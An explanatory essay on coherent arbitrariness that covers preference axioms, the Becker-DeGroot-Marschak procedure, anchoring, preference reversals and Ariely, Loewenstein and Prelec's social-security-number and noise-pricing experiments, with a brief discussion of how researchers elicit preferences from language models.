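# Coherent arbitrariness in human and language model valuations

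## What does it mean to have a preference, and how is one measured?

Coherent arbitrariness is a pattern in how people value things. Their valuations respond sensibly to differences between options, so they offer more for a fine wine than an ordinary one and ask for more money to put up with a long unpleasant noise than a short one. But the overall level of their prices depends on something irrelevant, such as a number they happened to see first. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) introduced the term and found that students with high social security numbers offered more for the same goods than students with low ones. Researchers now put similar questions to language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. With both people and models, orderly answers may come from stable values or from something else that happens to keep the answers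 in order.

### A ranking and its numbers

To prefer one thing to another is to rate it higher in a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that the comparison belongs to an agent, so "Ann prefers tea to coffee" is a claim about Ann and leaves open whether tea is better. Economists usually require preferences to be complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

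If preferences are complete and transitive, numbers can represent them. The chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates this with Jill, who lists foods on lined paper, with preferred foods higher up and ties on the same line. Bread is on the top line, a banana and a pineapple share the middle one, and an apple is on the bottom. Every food has a line because her preferences are complete, and no food needs two because they are transitive. Jill can now number the lines however she likes, provided that higher lines get higher numbers. The result is a utility function, an assignment of numbers to options in which preferred options get higher numbers. She could give bread 3, the banana and pineapple 2, and the apple 1, or she could use 100, 7 and 0 instead. Utility here means only a food's place on the list, not pleasure or usefulness.

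Those two numberings carry the same ordinal information, meaning the order of the options. They differ on the gaps. In one the banana sits halfway between apple and bread, in the other it is barely better than the apple. A claim about the size of gaps needs cardinal information, and Jill's list contains none. Gambles can supply it, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944. Offer Jill either a banana for certain or a ticket that gives bread with probability p and an apple otherwise, and look for the p at which she no longer minds which she gets. If she values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, then at that point

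u(banana) = p × u(bread) + (1 − p) × u(apple).

Suppose a person likes bread most and apples least, and is indifferent between getting her middle option for certain and a gamble that gives her bread with probability p and an apple otherwise. If p is 0.5, we can assign values of 3 to bread, 2 to the middle option and 1 to the apple. If p is 0.07, the values 100, 7 and 0 fit, because she likes bread so much more that a 7 percent chance of it makes up for the risk of getting an apple. Her indifference fixes the relative size of the gaps between the values, but we can choose the zero point and the unit freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

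The best-known argument that preferences should be transitive is the money pump. In the encyclopedia entry's example, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that she will keep paying regardless of her earlier trades, which is open to doubt. Violating transitivity can also seem reasonable. If each of a thousand cups of coffee has one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between them. Yet she may clearly prefer the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. Completeness is open to doubt too, because someone may have no answer to whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than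 the extinction of the giant panda.

Economic models usually make further assumptions, and these matter more here than the two axioms. The chapter lists several, including that preferences are stable, exist before the choice, and do not depend on how someone describes the options. Completeness and transitivity do not imply any of these. For example, Jill's list could satisfy both axioms today and be in a different order tomorrow. The chapter also notes that experiments have cast doubt on these three assumptions.

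A choice is also different from a preference. In the chapter's example, Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and drinks poison, although he could still have eloped with her. He chose death because he falsely believed eloping was impossible, not because he preferred death to eloping. Choices are evidence about preferences only together with some view of what the chooser believed.

### Prices, and how to get an honest one

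Money is a convenient scale for measuring preferences. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would pay to get something. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which she would give something up or put up with something unpleasant.

Simply asking for these amounts invites strategy, because a buyer who expects to pay whatever she names has a reason to name less. The standard remedy goes back to Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, and works like this for a buyer:

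1. She states the highest price she would pay.
2. A random device draws a price.
3. If the drawn price is at or below her stated price, she buys and pays the drawn price. If it is above, there is no sale and she pays nothing.

Suppose a bottle of wine is worth $20 to her. If she says $26 instead, the outcome changes only when the draw is above $20 and no higher than $26. At a draw of $23, she has to pay $23 for something worth $20 to her. If she says $14, the outcome changes only when the draw is above $14 and no higher than $20. At a draw of $17, she misses a purchase that would have left her $3 better off. Because her answer affects whether she buys but not the price she pays, the honest answer of $20 never does worse than another answer and sometimes does better.

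For WTA, the rule is reversed. The seller names a minimum price, and the deal goes ahead at the drawn price if that price is at least as high. If she asks for more than her true minimum, she can miss deals she would have welcomed, and if she asks for less, she may have to accept a deal she would rather have refused. The rule works equally well when people are paid to sit through something unpleasant.

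People do not always see that bidding their true value is the best strategy in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. Schubert (2023), in *Using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak Mechanism to Teach Willingness to Pay and Consumer Surplus*, ran it on 238 economics students with a $10 bill as the good. A $10 bill is worth $10 to everybody, so any other bid is clearly a mistake, whereas mistakes in bids for wine would go undetected because people value wine differently. The students had heard the best strategy explained and had taken a quiz on the rules, but only 64 percent bid $10 in the practice round. After more explanation, 93 percent did so in the round that counted.

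*On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* describes a growing body of experiments in which stated WTP shifts with the distribution of the random prices. By the reasoning above, that distribution should not matter to a buyer who knows what the good is worth to her.

The proof depends on that last condition. It assumes that a bottle is worth $20 to the buyer and shows that she does best to report that amount, but it does not show that such an amount exists. A buyer with only a vague sense that the wine is worth somewhere between $10 and $30 has every incentive to be honest but no exact value to report.

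### Anchors

When people are unsure of a number, seeing an unrelated number can shift their estimate. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 in front of their subjects. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among subjects whose wheel showed 10 and 45 among those whose wheel showed 65, although everyone could see that the number came from chance. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

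The number on the wheel is an anchor, which is a number that people encounter before making a judgement and that shifts their judgement toward it. People can also produce their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. The median guess was 512 when the problem began 1 × 2 × 3 and 2,250 when it began 8 × 7 × 6. The students had presumably multiplied the first few terms and then adjusted too little from that result.

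Both tasks have a right answer, so anchoring in them is clearly an error. But if an irrelevant number raises someone's willingness to pay for a bottle of wine from $15 to $25, we can't look up which amount reflects their actual preference.

### Looked up or made up

On one view of preference, people retrieve their values from memory when asked, perhaps with some error. On another, they construct those values while answering, from whatever comes to mind. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) opens with an old joke about three baseball umpires that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had used to illustrate the difference. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic concludes from his review of the evidence that preferences are constructed, as the third umpire's answer suggests. The decision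 researchers Payne, Bettman and Johnson took a similar position in 1993. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this position as the view that people construct their overall preferences when someone elicits them, and that the context and framing of the question affect the result.

Slovic's main evidence is the preference reversal, in which people choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. He and Sarah Lichtenstein offered pairs of bets to gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In a typical pair, the first bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The second gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and gamblers split about evenly when choosing between them. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88 percent put a higher price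 on the second, including 87 percent of those who had just chosen the first.

In a later experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, only 10 percent of the reversals came from intransitive choices. In the other 90 percent, the price a person set for a bet disagreed with how she chose between that bet and cash, most often because she had overpriced the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that asking people for a price in dollars draws their attention to the dollar amounts in the bet. When the prizes were non-monetary, such as cinema passes and dinners, reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent.

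Economists resisted this result at first. David Grether and Charles Plott designed a study to discredit it, with better incentives and many controls, but found the reversals again. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This gives some support to the view that people retrieve values they already hold, though it is unclear whether the penalties helped people learn what they really value or only made their answers consistent.

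Weber and Johnson argue in *Constructing Preferences from Memory* that people form preferences by questioning their own memory, rather than building them from nothing each time or keeping them fixed. The answers depend on the order of the questions and on what is easy to recall. A homeowner setting a price thinks first of what is good about the house, whereas a buyer may start with its faults. On this account, an anchor brings to mind the facts that agree with it. Measuring a preference can also change it. In one set of studies that Weber and Johnson review, asking people once whether they intended to buy a computer raised actual purchases months later by about a third.

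This middle view seems the most plausible of the three for people, since it allows for firm preferences about familiar things and unstable ones about the rest. It also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a person may construct an answer once and then recall it each time they are asked again.

### Asking a language model

A language model takes a text, called a prompt, and produces a continuation. To ask it for a preference, a researcher writes a prompt that describes two outcomes and tells the model to answer A or B, or one that describes a single item and asks for a number such as a price or a rating. The continuation usually involves some randomness, so the same prompt can yield A on one run and B on the next. Researchers therefore run the prompt repeatedly and record how often each answer comes up. They may also swap the order of the options, in case the model favours whichever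 comes first. Statistical models can then turn these frequencies into a score for each outcome.

Researchers usually send each query to a model in a fresh context, so the prompt contains none of the model's earlier answers. The model's weights also stay the same between queries, so it keeps no trace of those answers. Human subjects, by contrast, can't help being influenced by the previous question when they answer the next one.

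A forced choice produces an answer whether or not the model has a preference, so it makes the model's preferences look complete by design. The random-price procedure has no obvious counterpart for a system with no money to lose, so a model's willingness to pay (WTP) is normally its answer to a hypothetical question.

In *Position*, which considers the people whose ratings help train chatbots, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw four criteria for a genuine preference from survey research. A genuine preference stays the same over time, holds when the question is reworded, predicts what the person actually does, and fits with their related attitudes. A transitive ranking alone meets at most part of the last criterion.

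Ariely and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about inferring stable values from consistent choices. A person who remembered all her past choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it, even if her first choice was arbitrary, because she could check each new choice against the earlier ones. A model in a fresh context has no record of past choices, so memory can't explain its consistency, but something the prompts have in common could still push all its answers the same way. For both people and models, we still have to ask whether a stable value produced the consistent answers.

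## What did the 2003 pricing experiments find?

A researcher can tell stable values from merely orderly answers by changing something that should not matter and seeing whether all the answers move together. Ariely and colleagues did this in six experiments. In each, people first considered a yes-or-no question with a number in it, such as whether they would buy a bottle of wine for $34, and then put their own values on one or more options.

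### Six products and two digits

In the first experiment, researchers showed six products to 55 MBA students in the opening class of a market research course at MIT. The products were a cordless trackball, a cordless keyboard, two bottles of wine, a design book and a box of Belgian chocolates. The researchers described each product briefly without mentioning the shop prices, which averaged about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of her US social security number into a price in dollars. She said whether she would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most she would pay for it.

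The students knew that their answers could cost them money. A random device decided whether a sale would depend on the yes-or-no answer or on the stated maximum. If it depended on the maximum, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure applied. Ariely later contradicted this account in HuffPost's *The Fallacy of Supply and Demand*, where he described an auction won by the highest bidder. That kind of auction can give people a reason to bid less than they are willing to pay. But everyone in the class faced the same rules, so the rules can't explain a difference between students with high and low digits.

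The digits themselves were a good choice of anchor. According to the Social Security Administration's *Structure of the Social Security Number (SSN)* (2011), the last four digits simply counted upward within each batch of numbers. The last two therefore reveal nothing about a student's income or taste in wine. Yet the average prices rose with them:

| Fifth of the class, by digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine | Design book | Chocolates |
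|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 | $12.82 | $9.55 |
| Second | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 | $16.18 | $10.64 |
| Third | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 | $15.82 | $12.45 |
| Fourth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 | $19.27 | $13.27 |
| Highest | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 | $30.00 | $20.64 |
| Highest ÷ lowest | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

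Students in the highest fifth offered 2.2 to 3.5 times as much as those in the lowest, an increase of 116 to 246 percent. (HuffPost mistakenly reported the ratio as the increase, "216 to 346 percent higher".) Each fifth contains only about 11 students, so single entries are noisy, and three of the six prices dip between the second and third fifths. Splitting the class in half gives a steadier comparison. Students with above-median digits offered 57 to 107 percent more than the other half, depending on the product.

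The correlations between digits and prices ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. Squaring them shows that about 10 to 27 percent of the variation in prices goes with the digits, which is a lot for a meaningless number. When Ariely asked the students whether writing down the digits had influenced their bids, they dismissed the idea.

The students agreed much more about which products were worth more. More than 95 percent priced the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) makes the stronger claim that every student priced the better wine higher. The ratios between the average prices in the table were also fairly stable. In every fifth, the rare wine's mean price was between 1.35 and 1.59 times the average wine's, with no trend from low digits to high.

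The order is less stable across different kinds of product. The lowest fifth offered more for the chocolates than for the trackball, while the highest fifth offered more for the trackball. The groups were so small that this difference could easily be chance. Ariely and colleagues claim a stable order only within the wines and within the computer accessories.

The experiment had two limitations. First, the students considered their digits again before pricing each product, so the results don't show whether a single anchor has a lasting influence. Second, a student who doesn't know the retail price of a keyboard may be unsure what it is worth to her, or what she could resell it for, even if she knows how much she would enjoy using it. The next experiments needed something that people could try in full before pricing it and could not resell.

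### A noise with no market price

Ariely and colleagues asked people to price an unpleasant noise, a high-pitched 3,000 Hz tone similar to a broadcast warning signal. The noise had no market price to recall, but people could hear a sample first, so they knew what they were pricing. Earlier research had found that people hardly get used to such sounds or become more sensitive to them, so the researchers could play the noise repeatedly and ask for a new price each time.

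In Experiment 2, 132 people at MIT heard 30 seconds of the noise over headphones. About half were undergraduates, and most of the others were MBA students. One group considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, another whether they would for 50 cents, and a third group got no such question. Everyone then stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 and 60 seconds. They priced the three durations three times, some in rising order and others in falling order.

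These nine decisions were real, and the computer settled each one using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, drawing a price between 5 cents and $1. All participants saw the same chart of how likely each price was. After each answer, the computer also asked whether the participant would listen for 5 cents less and for 5 cents more. If the replies did not fit the stated price, it asked the participant to reconsider.

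The average price was 60 cents after the 50-cent anchor, 40 cents after the 10-cent anchor and 44 cents with no anchor. A 40-cent gap between the anchors therefore led to a gap of about 20 cents between the prices. The 10-cent group did not differ significantly from the group without an anchor, so only the high anchor clearly changed the average price. The 50-cent group also heard fewer noises and earned less, averaging 2.8 noises and $1.53, compared with 4.5 noises and $2.16 for the 10-cent group.

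People asked for more money to hear longer noises, averaging 28, 49 and 66 cents for 10, 30 and 60 seconds. They therefore wanted about 2.3 times as much money for six times as much noise. To check whether the anchor altered this pattern, the researchers divided each person's price for one duration by their price for another. These ratios did not differ significantly between the three groups, which suggests that the anchor scaled all of a person's prices by roughly the same factor. As a made-up example, someone might ask for 20, 34 and 47 cents after a low anchor, or 30, 51 and 70 cents after a high one. Either set of prices, seen alone, would seem to come from someone with a stable sense of how unpleasant the noise is.

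Practice did not significantly narrow the gap between the groups over the nine trials. Prices fell between the first and second rounds, but they fell in all the groups. The researchers also compared only the first and last trials, then examined the trend in each person's prices, and neither test showed convergence.

Experiment 3 addressed two possible objections to the earlier results. Participants might have taken the anchor as a hint, for example by suspecting that the noise carried a small risk to their hearing and that the experimenters had chosen 50 cents to match it. They also might not have thought hard about a few cents. In Experiment 3, ninety MIT students made their own anchors from three digits of their social security numbers, so that 678 became $6.78. The stakes were also higher, with noises ten times as long (100, 300 and 600 seconds) and random prices ten times as high. The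 students considered whether they would hear 300 seconds of noise for their anchor amount, and then priced each duration once.

The 2003 paper reports that the students used the first three digits of their Social Security numbers, but Ariely and colleagues wrote in 2005 that the students used the last three. The later version looks right, because the highest number anyone entered was 997 and the Social Security Administration does not issue numbers that begin with 900 to 999. The difference matters because the first three digits used to depend on the state where a person applied, so unlike the last three, they could correlate with differences in background.

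Students with digits above the median asked for $5.76 on average, while those below it asked for $3.55. Both groups asked for more money to listen to longer noises. The effect of the digits persisted even though the stakes were higher and the number was visibly arbitrary.

The order of the durations mattered too. Some students priced the shortest noise first and worked up, while others started with the longest and worked down. Their average prices were:

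| Duration | Shortest noise first | Longest noise first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 (first price) | $2.01 (third price) |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 (second price) | $3.65 (second price) |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 (third price) | $5.16 (first price) |

Whether students start with 100 or 600 seconds of noise, they have little idea what to ask, so they name a price not too far from their anchor. The two first prices, $3.78 and $5.16, are therefore fairly close, although one noise lasts six times as long as the other. Each student then bases her later prices on her first one. A student who started with 100 seconds knows that 300 must cost more, so she raises her price, while a student who started with 600 lowers hers. The first ends up asking almost $2 more than the second for the same 300 seconds of noise.

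As a result, the group that worked up asked for $5.56 to hear 300 seconds, and the group that worked down asked for only $5.16 to hear 600. Judging from the tests in the paper, a difference between group averages here has a standard error of about 50 cents, so the 40-cent difference doesn't establish that the first group really wanted more for half the noise. But within each group, the price rose by at least $1.50 from 300 to 600 seconds, and it is very unlikely that the second group wanted that much more for 600 seconds than the first group wanted for 300.

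Other studies that Ariely and colleagues cite had found something similar with more ordinary goods. In 1998, Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff asked people what they would pay for small and large quantities of household products such as toilet paper and tuna. The price difference between the two quantities was 2.5 times as large when the same person priced both as when different people priced each. In another study, the amount people would pay to clean up one polluted lake in Ontario was statistically indistinguishable from what they would pay to clean up all the polluted lakes in the province.

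### Auctions and repeated anchors

People pricing a noise alone have nobody to correct them, but in a market they can see what others ask. Ariely and colleagues expected that bidders in a market would come to agree with the people around them but would still be influenced by the anchor. There was some reason to think a market might weaken that influence, because an earlier experiment had found that trading roughly halved another judgement bias.

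They tested this in Experiment 4 with 53 MIT students in eight groups of six to eight. The students first considered hearing the noise again for either 10 cents or $1, and everyone in a group had the same anchor. They then bid for the chance to earn money by listening, again over nine rounds with noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. In each round:

1. Everyone wrote down the payment they wanted.
2. The experimenter put all the bids on a board.
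3. The three lowest bidders heard the noise, and each received the amount of the fourth-lowest bid.

The last rule serves the same purpose as the random price in the earlier experiments, because a winner's bid does not determine what she receives.

The average bids for the three durations were 24, 38 and 67 cents after the 10-cent anchor, and 47 cents, $1.32 and $2.11 after the $1 anchor. The average payment per noise was 8 cents in the low-anchor condition and 59 cents in the high-anchor condition. Over the nine rounds, the spread of bids shrank within seven of the eight groups and grew very slightly in the other. But the bids of the low-anchor and high-anchor groups did not move closer to each other, so the bidders in each group had learned to agree on a price that depended on their anchor.

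The high anchor roughly doubled the average bid for the 10-second noise and more than tripled it for the two longer ones, so the bids do not reproduce the neat ratios of Experiment 2. The statistical test for the effect of the anchor seems to treat the 53 students as independent, although each could see the other bids in her group after the first round. Eight groups provide less evidence than 53 independent people would. Since nobody bid against someone with a different anchor, the experiment also does not show what happens in a market where people start with different anchors, as they usually do, and where those anchors might partly cancel out.

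Real shoppers also see many prices, so it matters whether the latest one replaces the earlier ones. In Experiment 5, 44 MIT students heard three 30-second noises (a steady high tone, a high tone of varying loudness, and white noise, a steady hiss). Before pricing each noise, they considered whether they would hear it again for a stated payment. The payments were 10, 50 and then 90 cents for one group, and 90, 50 and then 10 cents for the other.

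| Round | Average price, rising anchors | Average price, falling anchors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33.5¢ (anchor 10¢) | 72.8¢ (anchor 90¢) | 39.3¢ |
| Second | 43.5¢ (anchor 50¢) | 63.2¢ (anchor 50¢) | 19.7¢ |
| Third | 45.3¢ (anchor 90¢) | 63.1¢ (anchor 10¢) | 17.8¢ |

By the third round both groups had met the same three amounts in different orders. The group that had started at 10 cents and just seen 90 asked for an average of 45 cents, against 63 for the other group. If people treated each amount as a piece of evidence about a fair price, the two averages should have matched. If the latest anchor mattered most, the group that had just seen 90 cents should have asked for more. The first anchor outweighed the latest one even though it had come with a different noise. Ariely and colleagues expected this from imprinting, their term for a first, partly arbitrary valuation that then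 fixes later ones. The gap halved after the first round, however, so "fixes" is a little strong for these figures.

The yes-or-no answers showed a similar pattern. In the first round, 55 percent of the students offered 10 cents would listen again, compared with 73 percent of those offered 90 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the third round, the figures were 41 percent for 10 cents and 82 percent for 90 cents. Ariely and colleagues infer that the students had by then formed a price of their own against which to judge an offer. Contrast with earlier offers may also have widened the gap, since 90 cents looks generous after offers of 10 and 50 cents, and 10 cents looks stingy after 90 and 50.

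### Annoyance ranks and the finger vise

A higher price in these experiments could mean that the anchor made the noise seem worse, or only that it raised the dollar amount people attached to the same unpleasantness. At the end of two experiments, Ariely and colleagues checked whether the anchor had changed how unpleasant the noise seemed, and they found no significant effect in either.

After the students in Experiment 3 finished pricing, they ranked 11 events from most to least annoying. One was hearing 300 seconds of the noise again. The others were everyday nuisances such as missing a bus by a few seconds, buying a spoiled carton of milk, having a blood test, dropping an ice cream and running out of toothpaste at night. The noise came second on average, just behind the missed bus and just ahead of the spoiled milk.

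Students with high digits had asked for about 60 percent more money to hear the noise. If the noise had also seemed that much worse to them, they should have ranked it as more annoying than students with low digits did. The difference in ranks was not significant (p = 0.25, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time). The order of the durations did not affect the ranks either, although it had changed the price students asked for 300 seconds of noise by almost $2.

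A small sample can miss a real effect, so the null result doesn't rule out an effect of the anchor on the noise's rank. The correlation between the two was −0.096 among 90 students, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.30 to 0.11. In the same sample, the difference in prices between students with high and low digits corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49. So if the anchor affected the ranks at all, it affected them much less than the prices.

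A small effect remains possible, but the direction of the estimate is unclear because Ariely and colleagues do not state how they coded the ranks for this test. If rank 1 means most annoying, as in the published list of events, a negative correlation means that high anchors went with slightly more annoyance.

The second check came at the end of Experiment 5. Each student put a finger in a vise. The experimenter tightened the vise until the finger just began to hurt, then turned the handle another quarter-turn. The student had to remember that level of pain. She then heard the noise from the first round again, answered the same question about the first anchor, and chose between 30 seconds of the noise and 30 seconds in the vise.

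If a low first anchor makes a noise seem less bad, the group that started at 10 cents should choose the noise more often. It did, by 72 percent to 64 percent, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.52). The percentages are consistent with two groups of 22, which would make the difference two people. With groups that small, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a moderate effect in the opposite direction to about 35 percentage points in the expected one. The vise result therefore adds little to the case that anchors do not affect comparisons, which rests mainly on the annoyance ranks.

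Those ranks still matter for what "arbitrary" means. Suppose a student finds the noise and the spoiled milk equally annoying, whatever her digits, but asks for $3.55 to put up with the noise when her digits are low and $5.76 when they are high. If her price for the milk also rose with her digits, the anchor would have changed how she uses dollars in general, and her comparisons between experiences could be quite stable. If her price for the milk stayed the same, her answers would be inconsistent, because she would price two equally annoying things differently. The students did not price the other events, so the experiment can't settle which is true.

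Ariely and colleagues lean toward the second possibility, suggesting that people keep their answers consistent only within a narrow range of similar decisions. In their example, a student with high digits who prices the average wine at $25 will almost surely price the better wine above $25. But when she decides whether to swap the better wine for a different kind of good, her earlier price, and therefore her digits, may have hardly any influence.

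### The pattern without money

The two null results raised the possibility that the effect depends on money, a fairly abstract way to express how much one dislikes a noise. For Experiment 6, Ariely and colleagues replaced dollars with minutes. They paid 59 people on the Berkeley campus $5 each to take part, and gave them a sample of the noise and a taste of an unpleasant drink of equal parts Gatorade and vinegar.

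The anchor was a hypothetical choice between a medium-sized drink and either one minute of the noise, for half of the participants, or three minutes, for the other half. Then, for each of three drinks, of one, two and four ounces, participants worked through a list of choices between the drink and a duration of noise, which rose in 10-second steps from 10 seconds to eight minutes. The experimenter would pick one line of the list at random and hold them to their choice, so an untruthful answer on any line could leave them with the option they liked less.

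People who had considered one minute of noise preferred the noise to the drink up to an average of 82 seconds. For those who had considered three minutes, the average limit was 162 seconds. Both groups accepted more noise to avoid a larger drink. The pattern therefore appeared without prices, when participants chose between two experiences they had just sampled.

This seems to conflict with the vise result, because a drink and a squeezed finger are both things to weigh against a noise. One difference is that in Experiment 6 the anchor and the answers were both durations of noise. In the other experiments, the anchors and the prices were both in money. Every clear effect in the paper is on answers that used the same scale as the anchor, and both null results are on answers that did not. This fits the idea that an anchor mostly changes how people use a particular scale, though only two null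 results support it and one of them is weak.

In the 2005 paper, Ariely and colleagues reported evidence to the contrary. They told 146 Berkeley students that their professor would give a 15-minute poetry reading. They asked half the students whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if they were paid $2. They then told everyone that the reading was free and offered to email them the time and place. Of those who had considered paying, 35 percent wanted to attend, compared with 8 percent of those who had considered being paid.

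That second answer was a plain yes or no, so a change in how people use dollars can't easily explain it. The first question seems to have affected whether the students saw the reading as a treat or a chore. Contrast could explain some of the difference, since a free reading seems better after a question about paying $2 than after one about being paid $2. But a similar gap between students asked about paying and those asked about being paid appeared in a follow-up, where students first heard a minute of the poetry and could see that the last digit of their social security number decided which question they got. The digit also set the amount in the question, but its size made no difference to how they valued the reading.

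## How can valuations be orderly and arbitrary at once?

Ariely and colleagues explain how a student's prices for wine can depend on her social security number and still come out in a sensible order. They suppose that she has no exact price in mind for a bottle, only a range of acceptable prices. She refuses if a shop asks for more than the top of her range and buys if it asks for less than the bottom. If the price falls inside the range, her preferences don't settle whether she buys, but she still has to answer, and anything at hand can influence her choice. Ariely and colleagues assume that she then remembers this first choice and treats it as a precedent for similar ones, which they call imprinting.

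### Two wines and a precedent

Their example is a student whose number ends in 25. At the start, her range is $5 to $30 for the average wine and $10 to $50 for the rare one, so $25 lies inside both. Suppose she says, for whatever reason, that she would buy the average bottle for $25. She no longer has to think about whether to buy the rare bottle at that price, because a better wine must be worth more. Her maximum prices also have less room to vary, since both must now be above $25 and her price for the rare wine must be higher.

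A refusal would have constrained her less. Her price for the average wine would have to be below $25, but she could still accept or refuse the rare wine at $25.

An earlier choice can guide the next one only if the person remembers it and sees what it implies. In their 2005 paper, Ariely and colleagues therefore expect valuations to be most orderly when numbers describe the options, the choices come close together, and the connection between them is obvious. They expect the most arbitrariness when what is being valued is ambiguous, and their example is a vacation with delicious meals and quiet reading on the beach, but also screaming children and money worries.

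Ariely and colleagues deliberately leave open how people settle the first choice and why anchors work at all. Some arithmetic shows how much a precedent could do without any further mechanism. Suppose the student has a range of $5 to $30, answers the yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, and then names the middle of whatever range remains:

- With an anchor of $10, a yes leaves $10 to $30 and a price of $20, while a no leaves $5 to $10 and a price of $7.50. The average is $13.75.
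- With an anchor of $25, a yes leads to $27.50 and a no to $15. The average is $21.25.

So an arbitrary answer followed by consistency is enough to make higher anchors produce higher prices. This result depends on the coin toss, though. If she instead drew a price at random from her range and said yes only when it was above the anchor, the average would be $17.50 for both anchors. The students' first-round answers in Experiment 5 were closer to the coin toss, since they were not much more likely to accept 90 cents than 10 cents.

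Precedent can't be the whole explanation, however. If the anchor is $90, the student refuses and learns nothing from refusing, since $90 was always above her range. Her average price should fall back to $17.50. But in the first experiment, the students with the highest digits offered the most for every product. They offered an average of about $21 for the chocolates, so most of them must have refused to pay the much higher price their digits gave. Apparently, a number can raise what people offer even when they refuse to pay it, so the explanation needs a theory of anchoring as well as one of precedent.

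### A model with one arbitrary number

A simple model helps to separate the orderly part of a valuation from the arbitrary part. It is only an illustration, and Ariely and colleagues do not use it themselves. Let

value = s × r(x),

where r(x) is the relative worth of option x and s is a scale that turns relative worth into dollars. The anchor sets s and leaves r alone.

Suppose someone values a lamp twice as much as a mug, and a chair twice as much as a lamp, so that r is 1 for the mug, 2 for the lamp and 4 for the chair. After a low anchor, s is $5 and her prices are $5, $10 and $20. After a high anchor, s is $15 and her prices are $15, $30 and $60. The order of the goods and the ratios between their prices stay the same. If we only asked her to choose between goods, we couldn't tell that s had changed.

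Cash reveals the change, because $8 is worth $8 whatever the anchor. With $8 and $25 added to the list, her full rankings are:

| Place | After the low anchor | After the high anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 in cash | Chair ($60) |
| 2 | Chair ($20) | Lamp ($30) |
| 3 | Lamp ($10) | $25 in cash |
| 4 | $8 in cash | Mug ($15) |
| 5 | Mug ($5) | $8 in cash |

Both rankings are transitive because each orders the options by a single dollar value per option. Both put the chair above the lamp and the lamp above the mug. But they disagree on three of the ten possible comparisons: $8 against the mug, $25 against the lamp, and $25 against the chair. In general, a comparison between a good and a sum of money flips when the sum lies between the good's low-anchor price and its high-anchor price.

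Each of these rankings looks fine on its own, but they conflict when the same person moves between them. She would sell her chair for $25 after the low anchor, then pay up to $60 to buy it back after the high one.

In the model, imprinting sets s to the first price someone names divided by the relative worth of the thing she is pricing. If she starts with the mug and says $12, then s is $12 and she will price the chair at $48. If she starts with the chair and says $12, then s is $3 and she will price the mug at $3. This is roughly what happened in Experiment 3, where students who priced the shortest noise first asked for more money at every duration.

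However, the fit is loose. In that experiment, starting with the shortest noise raised the average price by $1.77 for 100 seconds, $1.91 for 300 and $1.99 for 600. That looks more like adding about $2 to each price than multiplying them all by the same factor. The stable ratios in Experiment 2 fit multiplication better. But a single s can't apply to everything a person buys, since the highest digits multiplied the average price of keyboards by 3.5 and that of chocolates by only 2.2. The point about cash doesn't depend on these details, because adding $10 to the price of each good would also keep the goods in order while moving them relative to money.

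If s is arbitrary but r is not, people should respond sensibly to changes they notice and only weakly to overall levels. Ariely and colleagues suggest that this is true of crime. Studies of sudden, well-publicised increases in deterrence have found sizable drops in crime that tend to fade, while comparisons between places with different levels of punishment have given less consistent results. Ariely and colleagues also quote the economist John Rae, who argued in 1834 that a sudden tax on a wine might stop people from drinking it, but one that started small and grew slowly might not. These examples are suggestive at best, since a crackdown could also lose its effect if the police relax.

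### Why would an irrelevant number matter?

The idea that people treat the anchor as information explains these experiments poorly. A social security number carries no information about a keyboard, and in Experiment 5 two groups who had seen the same three amounts in different orders still asked for different prices. The idea probably does explain part of the influence of prices in real shops. If someone asks whether you would pay $50 for a bottle of wine, you might reasonably infer that it costs about that much, and your response to the anchor would then be rational.

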